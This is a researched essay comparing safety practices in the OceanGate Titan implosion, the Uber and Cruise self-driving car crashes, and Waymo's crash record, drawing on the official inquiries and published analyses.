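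Few other products can be tested hundreds of times in trials where failure does so little harm. Even Falcon 9 has not flown enough times to confirm that it meets NASA's target for crew safety, and Crew Dragon has flown far fewer times, so analysis had to supply the rest of the evidence. Engineers could also have used analysis to find some faults more cheaply, before any flight, such as the unsuitable strut and the unguarded feather lock. Testing was better at revealing the oxygen trapped in the helium tank, which nobody had thought to look for.

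Falcon 9's record doesn't show how well the method works without a demanding customer, because SpaceX had one almost from the start. That customer now has less leverage. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that work for US government agencies made up only a fifth of the company's sales in 2025. And until Starliner flies a crew again, SpaceX has the only American spacecraft available to take NASA's astronauts to the station, so NASA would find it much harder to refuse the company than it did in 2018.

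## What happens when a builder refuses outside certification? The Titan submersible

SpaceX needed NASA's approval before it could carry the agency's astronauts. OceanGate, a small American company, took paying passengers 3,800 metres down to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible that no outside body had certified. On 18 June 2023 the submersible, Titan, imploded on the way to the wreck, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who had co-founded OceanGate and ran it.

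### What classification involves

Builders of deep-diving submersibles usually have them certified by a classification society, a private body that sets technical standards for ships. The society reviews the design and materials, watches the critical tests and inspects the vessel before issuing a certificate. It then inspects the vessel regularly and can withdraw the certificate. The owner pays the fees, but the surveyors do not answer to the builder.

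Some governments, including that of the Bahamas, require submersibles to have a classification certificate. Others, such as Canada's, have few rules, so classification may be the only outside check. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) has classed around 100 submersibles since the 1960s, according to its *Pressure Hull Requirements for Passenger Submersibles*. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) counts nine other crewed submersibles that could dive to 4,000 metres in 2023. All nine had either been classed or met a military standard, though none was a passenger craft.

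### OceanGate's reasons for refusing

OceanGate originally meant to have Titan classed. It gave up in 2018, when Rush decided the process would take too long. He also told one critic that it was "too expensive".

The company gave loftier reasons in public. OceanGate's *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019) argued that operators cause most accidents at sea, and that classification checks the vessel but not how people run it. Both claims may be true, but mechanical failures may be rare partly because inspectors check the machinery.

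OceanGate also complained in the statement that classification societies could take years to approve a new design, and called educating outsiders about each innovation before real-world testing "anathema to rapid innovation". The delay was a drawback, but classification did not rule out new designs. DNV, a Norwegian society, had classed a privately owned submersible that could reach 11,000 metres, and another builder made a 4,000-metre craft with an acrylic hull to a society's requirements. Some societies also had rules for unusual materials such as carbon fibre, which required the builder to test them thoroughly.

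OceanGate compared itself to SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic, which it said relied on their own experts. The comparison left out NASA's scrutiny of SpaceX. Virgin Galactic was an even worse precedent, since its first SpaceShipTwo had broken apart after the builder's own experts overlooked the possibility of a simple human error.

Rush called classification "an impediment to innovation" and insisted, "No-one is dying under my watch", The Independent (2024) reported from the official hearings. Yet OceanGate's first submersible had a certificate, and in slides from December 2019 OceanGate (2019) said it was working with Lloyd's Register, a British classification society, on classing its next one. It wanted to use Titan in the meantime.

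### The warnings of 2018

In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, inspected the first version of Titan. He reported visible gaps and separated layers in pieces trimmed from the carbon-fibre hull, and asked for a full inspection before anyone dived in it. He also urged the company to have the American Bureau of Shipping certify Titan, according to Outside. Rush fired him within days. Lochridge complained to OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, but dropped the complaint after OceanGate sued him.

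The viewport's manufacturer had also warned that the viewport would need more testing, and offered a standard design certified for 4,000 metres. OceanGate kept the untested design to save money.

That March, specialists from the submersible industry drafted a letter to Rush (Marine Technology Society, 2018). They expressed "unanimous concern" about OceanGate's "experimental" approach and accused the company of misleading the public by advertising that Titan would meet DNV's standards. The Marine Technology Society never formally sent the letter, but Rush learned of its contents.

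The specialists acknowledged that they had a commercial interest in the industry's reputation. But they accepted testing as a valid way to prove a new technology, and asked only that a classification society review and witness the tests. Rush was therefore refusing outside scrutiny as well as an old method.

Testing exposed the first hull's weakness in 2019, when an employee found a crack after dives to almost 4,000 metres in the Bahamas. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition and soon lost his job, but OceanGate cancelled the expedition and later scrapped the hull.

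### How the second hull failed

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere resists pressure best. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium domes at the ends. This design was lighter and roomier, and so cheaper to transport and launch, but the board knew of no other carbon-fibre hull that had carried people into the deep ocean.

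OceanGate began work on a replacement hull in 2020. That summer, two one-third-scale models failed short of the Titanic's depth because their layers of fibre had become wavy during manufacture. OceanGate and its structural analyst then calculated, using theoretical values for the material, that the full-size hull could withstand 1.83 times the load at 6,000 metres. The analyst had recommended testing the real material, but documents indicate that OceanGate never did.

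To make the hull stronger, the manufacturer, Electroimpact, insisted on building the full-size cylinder in five thinner layers and curing each one separately. OceanGate objected to the cost, so Electroimpact paid it. OceanGate did not test a model made with the new method. Some fibres still came out wavy, and staff ground the bumps flat, which cut through fibres and left other waves hidden underneath.

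The finished hull passed four pressure tests, the deepest equivalent to 4,200 metres. Under an international standard, the test should reach 1.25 times the maximum working pressure, or about 4,800 metres for dives to the Titanic. OceanGate did not test that deep because the titanium dome might have deformed around the viewport. Engineers would also normally put full-size hulls made of a new material through hundreds or even thousands of pressure cycles.

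After the accident, the Canadian board tested pieces trimmed from the cylinder during construction. If those pieces were representative of the hull, its safety factor around the circumference was 1.11, below the 1.25 that OceanGate had adopted. A hull with so little margin can survive its early dives, but each dive may damage it slightly, leaving it weaker for the next.

The board estimated that a flawless cylinder would have used less than 0.00001 per cent of its life before the last dive. Using the weakest sample that American investigators tested, it calculated that Titan's cylinder could have used more than 82 per cent. Results from the strongest sample suggested that the hull should have survived. The board concluded that low strength and defects had probably combined to make the cylinder fail progressively.

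Titan reached the wreck 13 times before it imploded. Even if the hull had not weakened with use, 13 successes would have ruled out only a failure rate above about one in five dives, at 95 per cent confidence. A hull that wears out gets more dangerous with use, so the successes were even less reassuring.

### A monitor in place of a margin

When the analyst asked how OceanGate had modelled fatigue, the company replied that its acoustic monitor would detect damage as it happened. Carbon fibres make a noise when they break. Eight sensors inside the hull picked up these noises, and a display turned yellow and then red as the number of loud ones rose. At red, the pilot was supposed to abandon the dive. Separate gauges measured strain, the slight deformation of the hull under pressure, mainly so that staff could study it after the dive.

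The idea that monitoring could warn of a failure had some basis. According to the NTSB, OceanGate stopped the test of one scale model when monitoring data showed it was about to fail. But that model was in a laboratory and was built differently from the Titan. In an earlier test, an end dome had failed without warning from the strain gauges.

The monitor could save lives only if the hull made recognisable noises well before it failed and the pilot had time to escape. Titan took about two and a half hours to surface from the wreck, so ten minutes of ascent would have reduced the pressure by only about 7 per cent. A tested strength margin protects people even if nobody notices a problem.

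To show that the monitor worked, OceanGate would have had to crush several hulls built like Titan's and measure how much warning each one gave. Those tests would also have shown how strong the hull was and how long it lasted, so the monitor could not spare the company the testing it was supposed to replace.

OceanGate instead set the acoustic monitor's warning levels using earlier hulls and models made by other methods. The monitor's count restarted on every dive, and staff could not tell a broken sensor from a quiet hull while underwater. The submersible builder Patrick Lahey argued in his testimony, *Statement of Patrick Lahey*, that a properly designed hull needs no acoustic monitor. This goes too far as a general rule, since monitoring can usefully supplement a tested margin.

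Titan's own strain data could have helped. On 15 July 2022, as Titan came up from its 80th numbered dive, people inside and on a nearby boat heard a loud bang. Staff told passengers that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. Rush looked at the data and said, "Let's dive again and see what happens".

OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which made it hard to compare dives. The NTSB plotted strain against depth and found that the hull had begun to respond differently near the surface after the bang. It concluded that OceanGate should have retired Titan immediately. Titan made two more dives to the wreck that month, which may have made the bang seem harmless, much as successful launches had made the shuttle's O-ring damage seem normal.

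### Procedures that missed the hull

OceanGate had many of the outward signs of a safety management system. Staff held briefings before dives, paused for five minutes before major steps, and counted problems as "strikes", three of which would cancel a dive. They also gave each dive a risk score. The last dive scored 35, and only a score above 48 would have counted as a strike.

Some employees told investigators that safety was a priority and that the company encouraged them to speak up. Others said that managers ignored concerns about the design. Both accounts may be true, because a company can take care to prevent everyday injuries, such as those from small boats and slippery decks, and still neglect a rarer danger that would kill everyone aboard.

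The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) was the harshest of the three official inquiries. It found "glaring disparities" between OceanGate's written safety procedures and its actual practices, and said the company used firings to discourage people from raising concerns. Financial and customer pressure also took priority over the mission director's authority to cancel a dive. By the 2023 season, OceanGate had no director of engineering.

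The Coast Guard also found that Rush had misrepresented Titan as indestructible. Passengers knew the craft was experimental, but they could not give informed consent to a risk that the company had not measured and its chief executive had played down.

### Why nobody stopped the dives

Titan was covered by an American law that since 1993 has required the Coast Guard to inspect any small submersible carrying even one paying passenger. OceanGate never asked for an inspection. It called its passengers "mission specialists", gave them minor chores, and described Titan as "experimental", a category that does not exist in the Coast Guard's rules. A former technician testified that when he questioned this, Rush said he would "buy himself a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem.

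The Coast Guard's detailed guidance on passenger submersibles was voluntary and out of date, and international guidelines from 2001 were also voluntary. OceanGate began to register Titan in the Bahamas in 2019 but stopped after learning that the country required classification. Titan then sailed under no flag and dived in international waters.

Canada's transport department never inspected Titan. It knew the submersible was operating from St John's, Newfoundland, but not that it was unregistered. In June 2023 the country's fisheries department refused OceanGate permission to dive in a marine protected area, but no agency was checking the hull. The captain of the support ship had authority over loading and unloading the submersible, but not over its dives.

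OSHA received Lochridge's complaint five years before the accident. The U.S. Coast Guard described the lack of a timely investigation and the poor communication between the two agencies as a missed opportunity to intervene.

### Where the inquiries differ

All three inquiries found that OceanGate had not established how strong or durable its hull was, but they disagree about how it broke. The NTSB believes that layers of the cylinder separated around the time of the bang, that something caused further damage after the second of the later dives to the wreck, and that part of the wall then buckled. The Canadian board emphasises damage from repeated dives and says nobody can tell whether the bang changed the hull, because OceanGate did not inspect the hull thoroughly. According to gCaptain, the Coast Guard thought the failure began either in a glued joint near the front or in the carbon fibre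 nearby.

The NTSB also suspected that freezing weather during a winter outdoors and rough towing in 2023 had damaged Titan. A study for the Canadian board later found that the towing stresses were probably too low to matter.

The inquiries also disagree about the last message from Titan, which reported that the crew had dropped two weights. Both American inquiries treat this as a normal way to slow the descent. The Canadian board notes that the crew did it about 500 metres above the seabed, much earlier than OceanGate's procedures required. The crew may have been responding to a warning, but the implosion about six seconds after the message destroyed the data that could have shown whether they were.

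### A newcomer without much money

OceanGate only partly fits the pattern of well-funded newcomers. At times it could not pay wages, and in 2022 and 2023 it asked employees to defer their pay. It left Titan outdoors in Newfoundland because it could not afford to ship it home. It also reused the first hull's titanium domes and chose a cheaper grade of titanium than its designers had specified.

A richer company might have paid for the missing tests. It would also have had more to lose in court, whereas a company with few assets has less financial reason to prevent a disaster (the judgment-proof problem). But plotting the strain data against depth would have cost almost nothing, and more money would not necessarily have made Rush listen to people who disagreed with him. Outside review is most useful when the person in charge is sincerely wrong, as Rush seems to have been, since his presence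 on the last dive suggests he believed the hull was safe.

### Reforms

OceanGate has suspended all operations. In 2025 the NTSB recommended that the Coast Guard convene experts to study submersibles. It also recommended that the Coast Guard write binding rules, update its 1993 guidance, and ask the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, to make its own guidelines mandatory. The Coast Guard and OSHA have set up joint training and procedures for handling complaints like Lochridge's. As of June 2026, the Coast Guard's list of Titan announcements had no entries after August 2025, but this is only weak evidence that the new rules had not progressed.

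Canada published a bulletin in April 2026 that set out its requirements for passenger submersibles and added a duty to report dives. The Canadian board welcomed it but pointed out that such bulletins are not enforceable. In June the board made six recommendations to the transport department. One would require every crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, dives in Canadian waters or uses a Canadian support ship to follow the IMO guidelines, which call for classification or an equivalent national standard. This requirement would have covered Titan, but neither the board nor the NTSB can force a government to adopt its recommendations.

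## What did Uber and Cruise leave out? Two self-driving car accidents

Unlike Titan's passengers, who chose to dive, pedestrians have not chosen to share public roads with self-driving cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street.

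### Permission to test

In the United States, NHTSA sets standards for vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A car that drives itself did not fit either category well. Uber's test cars were ordinary Volvo XC90s that met every federal standard. They still met those standards after Uber added sensors and a computer and switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which no standard required. NHTSA invited developers to describe their safety work but did not require it, and it did not publish any evaluation of the descriptions it received. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), only 16 developers had submitted a description, while 62 held permits to test in California.

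State rules on testing self-driving cars varied widely, and 21 states had none in June 2019. California required a permit, trained operators and crash reports. Uber argued in 2016 that California's rules should not apply to its cars, because the cars needed a human at the controls at all times. Macrae (2022) recounts in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* that California revoked Uber's licences and that the company chose Arizona partly for its light regulation. Arizona did not require a company to apply for anything if it tested with an operator in the car.

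### The Tempe crash

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car was approaching at about 44 mph. The software was driving, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB used the car's data to work out how the software classified her.

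| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or none |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
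| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It needed an object's earlier positions to detect that the object was crossing the road, but it discarded them every time it changed the object's classification. Herzberg walked steadily across the road for more than four seconds while the software repeatedly treated her as something that had just appeared.

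Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks. Even if the software had recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, it could have predicted her path only from an unbroken record of her movement. Yet Uber knew about this hazard. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

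The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case the detection was wrong, and it did not alert the operator during that second. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, leaving any harder braking to the operator. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

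The one-second delay probably mattered. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Herzberg was about 73 feet away when the software recognised the emergency. Brakes take a fraction of a second to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at roughly half the speed or less. Uber's limits on automatic braking would have prevented such hard braking even without the delay.

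Uber had a safety reason for avoiding sudden stops. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking, but a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is more likely to be hit that way. Press reports cited by Macrae also suggest a less respectable motive. In November 2017 managers reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and the company removed some emergency braking a few days later.

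### Volvo's braking system

The Volvo had a factory-installed system that could detect pedestrians and brake for them, but Uber's equipment switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one command over another if they conflicted.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. When it avoided her, it slowed enough for her to walk clear but did not necessarily stop in time. Police calculated that in the actual crash she had needed only another 2.1 feet to get clear.

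The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo also had an interest in a good result. Its system was designed to protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car would have been going when the system braked. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. Volvo's system would therefore probably have saved Herzberg's life, although 17 out of 20 is not an estimate of that probability.

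### Safety management at Uber

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety on top of his own job, with no experience in safety management. The unit had a drug-testing policy for operators but applied it only sporadically, and never tested the operator in the Tempe crash, even afterwards. The NTSB found no sign that drugs had impaired her, but treated the lapse as evidence of how the unit followed its own rules.

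Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two employees. One watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator no longer had a colleague who could help watch the road and who would have noticed if the operator was watching television.

Macrae's account of the unit's culture relies heavily on journalists' interviews and leaked documents, so it is less reliable than the NTSB's findings. It describes a company trying to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018 and judging its progress by miles driven. Employees reportedly could not halt testing if they thought the cars were unsafe. Several near misses went unreviewed for days, including one in which a car drove on the pavement. A few days before Herzberg's death, a manager who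 had pursued those reviews advised colleagues not to drive the cars "more than is necessary".

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one at the wheel looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for jaywalkers and braked without the delay.

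Uber also switched Volvo's system back on. To keep the two systems from conflicting, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a way to rank braking commands. The conflict had been real, but engineers solved it within nine months once Uber made it a priority.

The unit created an independent safety department under experienced managers, gave every employee a way to request a halt to testing, and began building a safety management system, which it expected to finish by 2024. In December 2020, before the unit could finish the system, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, and to invest $400 million in Aurora.

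The rules changed less. Pennsylvania wrote guidance that used lessons from Tempe, but 20 months after the crash other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety assessments and to evaluate them. In 2021 NHTSA instead began requiring companies to report crashes, so the main federal check still came after a crash had happened.

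### The Cruise accident

Cruise started from a stronger legal position than Uber. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had allowed it to run cars with nobody inside to supervise them, and the state's Public Utilities Commission had allowed it to charge for rides. After the accident, Cruise commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the reports' timelines to reconstruct what happened. He notes that both reports excluded safety engineering from their scope and that Exponent's was heavily redacted.

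On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman started crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car had predicted that she would be out of its path in time, and it more than doubled its speed while she was still in its lane. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

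The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking first. For nearly two seconds before that, the Cruise software's predictions for the Nissan and the woman had been consistent with a collision, but Cruise had not designed it to account for collisions between other road users. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of the car. Exponent found that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked at that moment. Instead it sped up slightly and sent a braking command about half a second later. It hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her.

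Cruise wrote in early 2024 that its car "unavoidably struck her", which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's finding. The claim is easier to defend if the car is compared with a human driver, who probably could not have reacted in time. But developers claim quick reactions as one of the main advantages of self-driving cars.

The car stopped with the woman underneath it. It had already lost track of her because she was too close for its laser sensors to detect properly, and its software misclassified the collision as a minor side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after such an impact to avoid blocking traffic. It was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but partly because of a mapping error, it set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

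The car stopped a second time only because one of its wheels was spinning against her legs, which the software registered as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving.

The car was trying to reach what industry engineers call a "minimal risk condition". The phrase is misleading, because it means only that the car has come to a stable stop, and the manoeuvre to get there can be dangerous. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has accounted for every pedestrian nearby, and that a short wait for remote staff would have been worth the delay to traffic. But Cruise had been under pressure to avoid blocking traffic, after its stranded cars had blocked streets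 in San Francisco several times.

### Cruise's failure to disclose

The remote staff saw and heard enough to know that the car had hit someone and then moved, but Cruise's response team in San Francisco first classified the accident as minor. The team seems to have learned of the dragging only at about 3.45 a.m. By then Cruise had told reporters that the Nissan was to blame and that its own car had stopped immediately.

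More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise met its regulators later that morning. Staff planned to play the full video and, in Quinn Emanuel's words, let it "speak for itself". A poor internet connection interrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended at impact and did not correct its press statement.

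Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, accepts that the meetings with regulators are open to interpretation, but argues that Cruise's treatment of the public is not. He points out that Cruise specifically decided not to update its statement, which turned a mistake into a deliberate omission.

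Cruise also kept its fleet running. Its chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall record. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million driverless miles. With one such accident in that distance, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in about 200 million miles to one in 900,000. More importantly, other cars were running the same software and could have made the same mistake in similar circumstances.

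The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise then halted its operations across the country and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. The chief executive resigned, and nine other employees, including senior managers, left in December. The company also cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

In 2024 the Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission seems to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the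 accident was probably not the only reason.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for GM. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, which supports the view that the power to stop a company matters more than the power to fine it. But the DMV had issued the permits without discovering that the cars might drive off with someone underneath.

### The norms they skipped

Both companies neglected hazard analysis. Uber knew about jaywalkers but left them out of the software's design. Cruise's staff dismissed the kind of accident that happened as too strange to plan for, and one described the DMV's questions about it as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not replace a methodical search for hazards. An analyst who asked when it would be dangerous for the car to pull over would not have needed to imagine the Nissan, because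 a person could end up under a car in many ways.

Uber and Cruise both removed human backups before the software was ready to do without them. Uber cut the number of people in the car from two to one, and Cruise removed its only safety driver. Koopman thinks a safety driver in the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed down before the first impact. He also thinks the decision to take the drivers out had more to do with business and publicity than with safety.

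Cruise was better organised than Uber on paper. It had a written plan for responding to accidents, but employees abandoned it that night as "too manually intensive" and focused on the news coverage. INSAG had found the same gap between having procedures and following them at Chernobyl. Cruise had also received warnings. Its cars had repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews, and in August 2023, after one collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

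Driving more miles would have been a poor substitute for this work. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. At the average American death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.006 deaths over that distance. A system 100 times as deadly would still have had a better than even chance of completing those laps without killing anyone.

### Who else was to blame?

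Cruise's car did not start the accident. The Nissan's driver hit the woman and fled, and Smith objects that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" is an incomplete summary. That is a fair defence for the first impact, but the Cruise car might have avoided the second, and it alone caused the dragging. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Self-driving cars also have to cope with other people's bad driving, which is common.

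The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting in time to prevent the crash. Herzberg was also crossing where signs prohibited it, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

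The operator broke a clear rule and was fairly blamed. But Uber expected its software to have faults, and she was its main protection against them. Decades of research in aviation and other industries had shown that people are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail. Uber's software may not have been that reliable, since operators intervened once every one to three miles, according to press reports cited by Macrae. On this trip, though, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing help, and the operator had completed the route 73 times before.

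In the 11 months before the crash, Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones, even though it checked the cameras in its cars only occasionally. A camera filmed the operator in the crash throughout her trip, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed her recordings. Her inattention caused the last safeguard to fail, but Uber had already removed or switched off the others.

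Cruise is harder to fit into any theory about newcomers, because GM, one of the oldest carmakers in the country, had bought it in 2016 and held about 80 per cent of it. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM", so GM's experience may have had little influence on the cars. Smith notes that the law firm's clients included GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The report therefore doesn't establish whether GM failed to supervise Cruise or chose not to.

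The report mentions that Cruise told NHTSA about the dragging only in its third written report, at GM's urging. GM had learned the importance of disclosure in 2015, when it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over an ignition-switch defect it had concealed from the same regulator. After the accident, GM sent its own managers to help run Cruise's legal, communications and government affairs teams. Until then, at least, being owned by an established carmaker had not given Cruise the habits of one. Weak federal rules don't fully explain Cruise's record either, because Waymo built a much better one under the same rules.

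## Does a good operating record settle the matter? Waymo and Tesla

Waymo, a sister company of Google, is the strongest evidence that a newcomer can do better than the industry it enters. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than 50 times as far as Cruise's had at the time of its accident. On its safety page, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes per million miles that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, Waymo's rates imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

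| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Three serious crashes are few enough for chance to matter, but even 8.8, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, would be 85 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. The improvement is smallest in rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars were in 88 that injured someone, compared with an expected 169.

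### How Waymo estimates the human figure

The figures for human drivers are estimates, so the comparison depends on how Waymo calculates them. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. Crashes are more common in dense areas, where robotaxis do much of their driving, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

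Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the human figure would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are in those comparisons.

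Waymo compares its cars with human drivers by crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. The average crash reported to American police involves 1.8 vehicles, and the official mileage includes the miles driven by all of them. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with a human crash rate would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

The estimate still has several limitations. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have helped to cause without touching anyone. Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and if it cannot get the report it classes the case as unknown, so the true count could be higher than three. The result also depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for less than a third of the miles but more than half of the serious crashes expected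 of human drivers. But outside San Francisco, Waymo had one serious crash where human drivers would be expected to have about 25.

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a separate rate for sober, attentive drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent models and 92 per cent fewer than all cars, so newer equipment explains little of the gap.

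The human figure would have to be about 19 times too high for the difference in serious crashes to disappear. None of these problems is nearly that large. On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's cars almost certainly injure fewer people than human drivers do.

Critics cited by Quartz object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, that severe crashes are too rare to give large counts, and that most of the data come from Waymo or its partners. The first objection limits where the result applies, and the confidence interval already allows for the second. The third is partly right. Peer-reviewed journals have published Waymo's method, but the latest of those papers covers only 56.7 million miles. However, the crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, and filing false ones can lead to criminal penalties, as it did for Cruise. Anyone can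 download the data and repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted by Waymo (2026), thought the consistency of the results across cities strengthened the conclusions.

### Deaths

The record is much less informative about deaths. Waymo does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

By the 3/*p* rule, a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars at least match the national death rate. Waymo was just short of that in June, when it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably got there in July. But each death raises the requirement. After two deaths it would be about 580 million miles, which Waymo would reach around the end of 2027 at its June pace.

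The three serious crashes may have involved no deaths. If each had killed one person, Waymo's death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, almost the same as the national rate of 1.09. That comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. So Waymo's record is very convincing evidence of fewer injuries, but it is still compatible with no reduction in deaths.

A lower death rate is still likely, since many of the same mistakes cause both deaths and serious injuries. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo has an interest in the result, but a company needs this kind of evidence when deaths are too rare to give a reliable rate.

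### The norms that Waymo kept

Waymo's success is weaker evidence against established safety norms than it appears, because the company followed many of them. It began as a Google project in 2009 and tested its cars for years with employees behind the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to cities where driving is harder.

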